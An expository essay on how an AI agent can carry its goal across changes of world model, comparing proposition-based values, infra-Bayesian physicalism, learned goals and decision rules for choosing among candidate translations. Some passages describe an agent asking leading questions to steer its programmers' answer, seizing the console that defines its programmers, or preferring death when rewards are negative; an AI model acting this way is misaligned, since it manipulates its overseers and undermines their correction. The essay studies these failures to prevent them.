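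A better-designed function of the observations can avoid rewarding the fake pictures. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that the agent learn a model from its history and calculate utility from that model. This utility can still be a computable function of the history. An agent that counted diamonds in its model would not count the recording, because the model would include the machine playing it. The agent would also have a reason to protect its camera. But it now needs a rule for recognising diamonds in whatever model it learns, so defining the utility function still requires solving the translation problem.

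Even a goal that is about observations leaves some choices open. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers histories that end, as when the agent dies. One option is to add up the rewards received before the end. The agent then has a reason to survive if rewards are always positive, but a reason to die if the designer subtracts a constant that makes them all negative.

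The utility function must also be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference. Suppose pressing a button at step n earns 1 − 1/n and never pressing it earns nothing. Pressing one step later always earns more, but waiting forever earns the least, so there is no best plan.

### Goals over propositions

Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that value should attach to the things an agent thinks about, rather than to complete descriptions of the universe. It uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, the framework starts with propositions the agent can entertain, such as "It rains" and "I will pick up the pen". Each has a probability P and a desirability U. In Bolker's version, any possible proposition can be split into more specific ones, so there is no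 bottom level of states.

The averaging condition ties value to probability. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, let A be "the diamond is in the vault" and B be "the diamond is in the drawer":

P(A) = 0.3, U(A) = 10; P(B) = 0.1, U(B) = 2

U(A or B) = (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 8

These values don't require a utility function, although they look like averages of one. Demski says in a comment on his earlier post *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* that it is practical to think of agents as having expected values for everything, without an underlying utility function.

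An agent of this kind can go on valuing "there is a diamond here" while its physics changes. When it learns to ask whether the carbon is carbon-14, the old proposition splits in two, and the values of the parts must average to the old value. Suppose a diamond was worth 10, and the agent thinks a given diamond has a 20% chance of being made of carbon-14. All of these assignments satisfy the condition:

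| Value of a carbon-14 diamond | Value of any other diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 10 |

The first agent doesn't care which kind of carbon it uses, the second wants only carbon-14, and the third avoids carbon-14. Demski hopes that something like logical induction could guide an agent's values as it reasons. Logical induction is a method for gradually making a program's probabilities for mathematical statements consistent with each other.

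Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this rule is missing. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The objection seems right, because consistency alone allows every row of the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that one could complete a person's preferences coherently, which doesn't determine which completion to choose.

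The framework also doesn't help when a goal has no counterpart in the agent's new model. Once an agent is certain of relativity, it assigns probability zero to "the lamps flash at the same absolute moment". The averaging condition then doesn't constrain that proposition's value, and the agent has nothing to aim for, because the proposition can't be true.

Another ambiguity arises if the agent keeps only its preferences between propositions. Suppose one agent gives A and "not A" probability 1/2 each, with values 1 and −1. Multiplying each probability by 1 + U/2, where U is the proposition's value, and dividing each value by the same factor gives a second agent that assigns A probability 3/4 and value 2/3, and "not A" probability 1/4 and value −2. Applying the same change to every more specific proposition makes the two agents rank all propositions in the same order.

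The two agents can still disagree after a change of model. If the new model gives some action a 60% chance of making A true, the action is worth 0.2 to the first agent and −0.4 to the second, so only the first would prefer it to an option worth 0. An agent therefore has to know which of its old numbers were beliefs and which were values, because the new model replaces only the beliefs. Preferences determine the split between beliefs and values only if values are unbounded both above and below.

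Demski's second reason for dropping utility functions is that some reasonable ones can't be computed, such as a function that equals 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. An agent might still be able to calculate the probability of a press. Kosoy replies that this probability can also be impossible to compute. If someone runs a random program and presses the button when it halts, a program can simulate this process step by step, but no program can calculate the overall probability of a press.

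### Goals over computations

Kosoy would keep utility functions but change their input. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and what every program outputs. Each hypothesis can have its own physical states, so one might describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

Kosoy and Appel considered giving each hypothesis a map from its own states to a fixed set on which the goal is defined, as φ does. They rejected this because the map would allow short descriptions of strange laws of physics. Once a hypothesis specifies which states contain red paperclips, for example, it needs few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when every paperclip is red.

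They proposed instead that utility should depend on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. To test whether the universe runs a program, one compares how the world would look if the program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the two would look completely different, the universe is running the program. Suppose a lamp would be lit with probability 0.9 if the output were 1 and with probability 0.2 if it were 0. These distributions differ by 0.7 in total variation, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7.

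The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. If it already knows that 2 + 2 = 4, the universe always counts as running that sum. The agent also can't represent its uncertainty with a single probability distribution, because then nearly every program would count as running. Instead, it uses a set of distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them, which is what makes the approach "infra-Bayesian".

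Since the test depends on what the agent already believes, Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. They suggest there may be, because an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world, but they leave the question open. If there is no such fact, two agents with the same utility function could evaluate the same universe differently.

The theory gives the utility function the same input in every model. A goal stated over programs therefore carries over unchanged from a model of tennis balls to a model of quantum fields, and no one has to find a map between the models' states. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) adds that all the agents it describes share this input, which makes it easy to define when two of them have the same goal.

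This restricts what the agent can value. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), Kosoy accepted that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. An agent that wants diamonds would value a computer simulating a world full of diamonds as much as real diamonds, even if its designer needed real ones for drill bits. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replied that it couldn't, because the agent doesn't care what the programs run on.

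The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine two servers running the same program in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. The example is a good reason to distrust counting copies, but the view also means that an agent couldn't prefer one of two identical corridors if both ran the same programs.

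The original theory has a stranger consequence, called the monotonicity principle. Running more programs can never make things worse, so the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and an agent can't want to prevent a program that amounts to a person suffering. The principle holds because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further programs. The agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, and since it plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by preferring that the program not run. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people seem to have preferences that break this rule, and suggest either that people are imperfect physicalists or that something is wrong with the theory.

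The 2025 post removes the principle by changing the test for which programs are running. Under the new test, a program can count as not running, so an agent can object to suffering. But the test gives up the natural property that learning more never adds possibilities. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and the agent knows nothing about how it relates to the physical world. The program then counts as not running. If the agent becomes certain of the output, the program counts as running, which the test had previously ruled out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves finding a set of requirements that only one test could meet to future work.

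Neither version determines what counts as a diamond. Kosoy and Appel say that a designer has to choose a theory of physics in which to define it. The designer could use everyday physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or use quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and they say that no single choice is right. The agent then values programs that simulate the chosen physics with diamonds in it.

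So the ambiguity moves from the map to the choice of program. This is still progress, since the designer chooses once instead of at every change of model. But a program that simulates outdated physics may give outputs that no real diamond matches, and the universe might then not count as running the program. Kosoy and Appel allow the chosen physics to be incomplete, which should help, but they leave open how to handle physics that involves chance.

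Researchers have also begun to apply the theory to quantum physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines an interpretation based on which computations the physical world runs. Kosoy's early version, described to Filan, treats the universe as measuring every quantity at once. It requires each quantity to follow the Born rule separately but assumes nothing about how the results are correlated.

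### Goals learned from examples

The commenter on Arbital's page who wanted the agent to learn what its goal refers to also argued that the translation problem comes largely from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model, but nobody expects that approach to work for human values. Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the work on the problem began, had offered a subtler justification in conversation, but the commenter knew of no published version.

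Learning removes the need for a map between models. Suppose the agent has a thousand labelled photographs of diamonds and other stones. The photographs are observations, so they stay the same when the model changes, and the agent can use them again to learn a definition of diamond in the new model's terms. Unlike AIXI's reward, which is itself the goal, the photographs are evidence about the goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes a related proposal by Dewey (2011), in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observation which ones to give most weight.

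The ambiguity moves to how the agent generalises from its examples. Photographs of ordinary diamonds don't settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The answer for an unlabelled case can also change with the model. In an everyday model, "hard, clear stone" may be the simplest definition that fits the examples, and it would include moissanite, which is made of silicon and carbon. In a model of atoms, "carbon bonded to four other carbons" may be simpler, and it excludes moissanite. Moving to the atomic model improves the definition in this case, but later changes of model may not.

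Arbital's article partly answers the commenter. An agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but if its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any in a model made of quantum fields. The commenter replies that the agent should also learn what "programmer" means.

The article also considers defining diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a picture has several causes, including the stone, the camera and the photographer, so the agent still has to know which one the designer meant. The article also warns that if a very advanced agent can model distant superintelligences, one of them could decide to run many simulations of the agent, and the most probable cause of the agent's pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

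## Acting when several translations remain

Demonstrations, labelled examples and a preference for simple maps can rule out many translations and still leave an agent with more than one. Suppose M1 and M2 remain, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can take act a, b or c, or it can give up some utility to ask its designers which translation they meant and then take the best act under that one.

| | Score under M1 | Score under M2 | Weighted average | Worst case |
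|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 10 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| Act b | −5 | 10 | 1 | −5 |
| Act c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent that can't ask takes a if it maximises the average and c if it maximises the worst case. If it can ask, it should do so under either rule.

### Averaging over the candidates

An agent with several candidate reward functions could average over them, as agents already do with uncertain facts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that maximising this average is the same as maximising a single function, the mean of the candidates. When the candidates come from translation maps, the mean corresponds to a mixture of the maps, which passes the matching conditions if each map does. An agent that averages has therefore settled on a single translation, perhaps one that nobody intended. If the old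 switch were x under M1 and y under M2, the agent would count having only x on as 0.6 of a success.

A simpler rule is to follow the candidate with the highest weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses this rule, under the name My Favourite Theory, for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. One objection is that the rule's choice depends on how finely one divides the candidates. Suppose M1 is split into two slightly different translations that agree about a, b and c, each with weight 0.3. M2 then has the highest weight, so the agent switches from a to b. The split doesn't change the choice of an agent that averages over the candidates.

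However, the act that averaging selects depends on the units of the scores. If someone multiplies all of M2's scores by 10, the averages become −14 for a, 37 for b and 13.8 for c, so the agent takes b. A very unlikely candidate can also change the choice. If a candidate with a weight of one in a million gives b a score of 10 million and the other acts 0, b's average rises by about 10 and b overtakes a. Averaging therefore works only if the scores are on a common scale and no candidate assigns extremely large scores.

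### Putting the candidates on one scale

Translations of the form U∘φ share a scale because they all take their values from the same U, but candidates made by rebuilding the goal in the new world model may not. For "as much diamond as possible", one candidate might count grams and another might count atoms. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so if an agent averaged the two, the atom count would determine almost every choice.

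Moral philosophers face a similar problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain that a theory's ranking of options and gambles determines its numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. If we set the units using a case on which two theories agree, the result can depend on which case we choose. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts this as 9. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, might use the square root of a person's total years. For a 16-year-old the gain is √25 − √16 = 1, and for a 64-year-old it is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. Under both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. But if we give saving one person the same value in both theories, a prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units when the person is 16 and about 16.5 when the person is 64.

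Translations of one goal are usually easier to compare than moral theories, because they were built to fit the same familiar cases. If one translation counts grams of diamond and another counts atoms, we can put them on a common scale by giving a gram of ordinary diamond the same value under both. This works as long as the translations agree about how much better one familiar case is than another.

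If there is no such agreement, one can rescale the candidates to give them equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. Suppose two equally likely theories score three options like this:

| | First theory | Second theory | Second theory, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

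Without rescaling, C has the highest average, at 50. After rescaling, B does, at 9, and it is a good compromise because both theories rate it highly. The same method would undo the multiplication of M2's scores, so the agent would choose a again.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that Lockhart's method gives too much power to theories that sort options into just two groups. Suppose Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Lockhart's method gives both theories equal ranges, so one lie counts as being as bad as that outcome, and Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose equalising the variance instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, because there are infinitely many possible options, one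 must first decide how much each counts towards the average, and there may be no principled way to do that.

It also seems wrong to give every translation equal influence. The one-switch model has an exact map that gives "on" a probability of 0.51 when x is on and 0.49 when x is off. The translated utility hardly varies, as it should, because the map hardly depends on x. Equalising ranges or variances would scale this utility up fifty-fold, giving it as much influence as the map that identifies the switch with x.

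Rescaling separately for each decision can even leave the agent worse off under every candidate. Suppose two candidates have equal weight, and the agent is offered a deal that gains 1 under the first and loses 3 under the second. It would normally refuse. But suppose a third option changes nothing under the first candidate and loses 30 under the second. After rescaling, the loss of 3 is a tenth of the second candidate's range, while the gain of 1 is the whole of the first's, so the agent accepts. If it then accepts a deal with the two candidates' roles swapped, for the same reason, it ends up 2 worse off under both. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid comparing theories, including equal variance.

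### Inverse Reward Design and the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with certain environments in mind, so it is weak evidence about anything those environments lacked. A candidate reward is likely, on this view, if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under the candidate in the training environment:

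P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

A larger β means that the designer is better at choosing rewards.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests the idea in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map contains no lava, and the designer forgets to mention lava in the reward, but it covers 5% of the test map. Every possible reward for lava fits the training equally well, so the robot considers many of them and picks the route whose worst score under those rewards is highest. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no "lava" category and described each square by 50 numbers.

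The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier resembles a translation map that forces each new state into an old category, discarding information that could have been used to recognise lava as new.

The worst-case rule needs a reference point because adding a constant to one candidate's scores can change which act the agent chooses. In the opening example, suppose the agent scores each act by how much better it is than a. Act c then scores −7 under M1 and 8 under M2, and asking scores −2 and 13. Both have negative worst cases, while a scores 0 under both candidates, so the agent takes a without asking. The agent always stays with the reference unless some alternative is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with average behaviour in training,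 probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. An agent with an entirely new model may not have such a reference.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) also acknowledges that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, and that the method needs a candidate close to the true reward. If every candidate overlooked a danger, planning for the worst of them would give no protection against it. The paper suggests that follow-up questions to the designer will be an important part of the solution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) narrows the list of candidates by asking the designer to compare reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines these questions with cautious planning.

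### When one candidate is degenerate

M3 is a degenerate translation that scores every act at −10, as a constant map could. Adding it makes the worst case −10 whatever the agent does, so all the acts tie, including asking. If M3 also included a penalty for asking, asking would come last.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes breaking such ties by choosing the act with the highest total score among those with the best worst case. If the agent can't ask, this picks c, which totals −4, while the others total −5 each. But the tie-break applies only to exact ties. If a scored −9.9 under M3, the worst-case rule would choose a, and the scores under M1 and M2 would not affect the choice.

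Another rule, minimax regret, measures how far each act falls short of the best act available under the same candidate. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, it chooses the act with the smallest maximum shortfall. Acts a and b can each fall short by 15, while c never falls short by more than 7, so the agent takes c. M3 no longer affects the choice because all acts are equally good under it. However, minimax regret compares shortfalls across candidates, so it depends on each candidate's units of utility.

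A third approach is to be pessimistic by degrees. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies language models that people train with human ratings, and gives each answer the value

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and E is the average over the candidates. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives the worst case. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the opening example, a is worth 3.7 when β is 100, so the agent prefers it to c. When β is 10, a is worth only 1.3, and the agent takes c. M3 can't change the ranking for any positive β, because it adds the same amount to the average inside the logarithm for every act.

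If the agent can't ask, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Original scores | M2's scores multiplied by 10 | M3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | a | b | a |
| Worst case | c | c | All tie |
| Minimax regret | c | b | c |
| Pessimism with β = 10 | c | c | c |

The last row looks the most robust, but β has to be in the goal's units. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the choice as dividing β by 10. In the language-model setting, β comes from a separate penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. An agent translating its goal would need some other basis for choosing β.

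None of these rules works when the list contains both the intended goal and its exact opposite with equal weights. The average is then zero for every act, and the three cautious rules favour whichever act changes least under either version. The matching conditions can allow such a pair, for example when a button flips the switch and the agent can read "on" as "off". The designers therefore have to remove the reversed goal before any of these rules can help.

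An agent may also be unsure which rule to use, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this regress makes the project fail. Others reply that it still helps to consider more of one's uncertainty, and under fairly strong assumptions the rankings eventually converge.

### Staying close to familiar situations

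Stuart Armstrong and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that worked in one setting stop working in another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the skill needed to handle it as extending a concept or goal safely to a more general context. When a goal splinters, candidate translations that gave the same results on the old cases give different results on a new one, which is a useful signal that the agent should be careful. If two definitions of diamond differ only on carbon-14, the agent has no reason to hesitate over an ordinary diamond, however new its surroundings are.

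But if all the candidates share a mistake, they won't disagree, so some methods penalise unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a system that generates many answers and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. It subtracts a penalty from each estimate based on how badly one network predicts another's output, because a large error suggests that the answer is unusual. Its theoretical guarantee covers a case where the estimated reward is right about the features that matter but also responds to irrelevant ones. For the guarantee to hold, the penalty must be proportional to the strength of that response, and a designer would not usually know that strength.

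In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that is cautious because it believes rewards as low as −L are possible, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new could raise its rewards only slightly but could lower them a lot. If the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 100, a plan that otherwise earns 1 at every step reaches this threshold when the agent assigns about a 2% probability to an immediate and permanent fall to −100.

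They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own planning never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. This definition of novelty suits an agent whose model has changed, because it applies to the history of actions, observations and rewards rather than to the model's states. The approach doesn't identify the right translation, but it limits the damage from a wrong one if the mentors are safe and the dangerous event has a short description.

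### Asking people

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* gives a simple case where caution alone can't determine which classifier is right. The benchmark uses pictures of faces with a word written on them. In training, "happy" appears on happy faces and "sad" on sad ones, so a classifier could be learning to recognise emotions or to read text. When the word and the face don't match, the correct answer depends on what the designer wanted. The benchmark's solution is to generate both classifiers and ask a person which is right.

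In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a video game to compare averaging candidate goals with asking a person to choose between them. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but could be anywhere in the 50,000 test levels. A character that moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin in 55.5% of test levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.1%, mostly by running into it. Their own agent looked at some of the new levels without receiving rewards and produced two candidate goals: reach the coin, and reach the right-hand end. Maximising the average of the two raised the success rate to 65.4%. Having a person choose between two pictures, one for each goal, raised it to 71.7%.

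This supports asking, but the conditions were easy. The list had only two goals, one of them was right, and a person could tell them apart at a glance. The algorithm that produced the list is also proprietary. In harder cases, finding a short list that includes the right goal may take most of the effort.

Arbital recommends asking over averaging, especially when the likely candidates call for different strategies. In the opening example, an agent that knew the right translation would always score 10, while the best act without asking averages 4, so a reliable answer is worth up to 6. If both candidates favoured the same act, the answer would be worth nothing. Even imperfect answers can be worth getting. If asking lowers the score by 2, it is still better on average than taking act a as long as the answers are right more than about 73% of the time.

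The agent also has to know when to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can make permanent mistakes and asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the rate at which it asks both go to zero over time.

The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state applies to similar ones. Choosing that measure can involve a value judgement. A carbon-14 diamond is very close to an ordinary one if similarity depends on chemical bonds, but not if it depends on radioactivity. The guarantee also weakens as states become more detailed. If it takes ten numbers to describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(21/22) over T steps. Leaving constants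 aside, a million steps would only about halve the bound on the average shortfall per step.

### Finding the right people and keeping the question fair

To ask its programmers, the agent has to find them in its new model, so the translation problem can return. Arbital describes a dilemma in defining "the programmers". If the designers define them by what the agent senses, such as messages from a particular console, anyone who controls the console counts as a programmer, possibly including the agent. If the definition is broader, so that the programmers can change the equipment, it needs translating whenever the model changes.

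Arbital suggests describing the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code, which may be easier to recognise in a new model than a description in terms of atoms. It also suggests that the problem may be manageable in practice if most updates leave some levels of the model intact. New physics rarely changes which person is at the keyboard, so an agent could keep using its everyday model to find people while it waits to learn what "carbon" should mean. This is a good answer for most discoveries, but it would fail if the everyday level itself changed, for instance if the programmers could be copied and the copies disagreed.

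The agent must also have nothing to gain from influencing the answer. Suppose b scores only 4 under M2, and asking doesn't lower the score. A fair question leads to a score of 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, an average of 7.6. But the agent could ask a leading question that always gets the answer "M1". If it measures success by whichever translation the programmers name, it expects a score of 10 from the leading question and so prefers it.

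Arbital therefore proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its future actions can't change. The answer is then only evidence about what the programmers already meant. A leading question provides no evidence, so the agent would still have to act on the original weights. Its best act would then average 4, so it now prefers the fair question.

This works if the programmers had a definite meaning in mind. If they had never thought about carbon-14, their answer is a new decision rather than a report of what they meant, and the agent's description of the case can influence it. *Value generalisation 2*, a later essay on Armstrong's research programme, describes giving a language model the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. The story called the chicken a small, pale and stupid fellow,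 and the model concluded that the chicken was human. A programmer who saw only the agent's summary of a new situation could make the same kind of mistake, even if the agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone.
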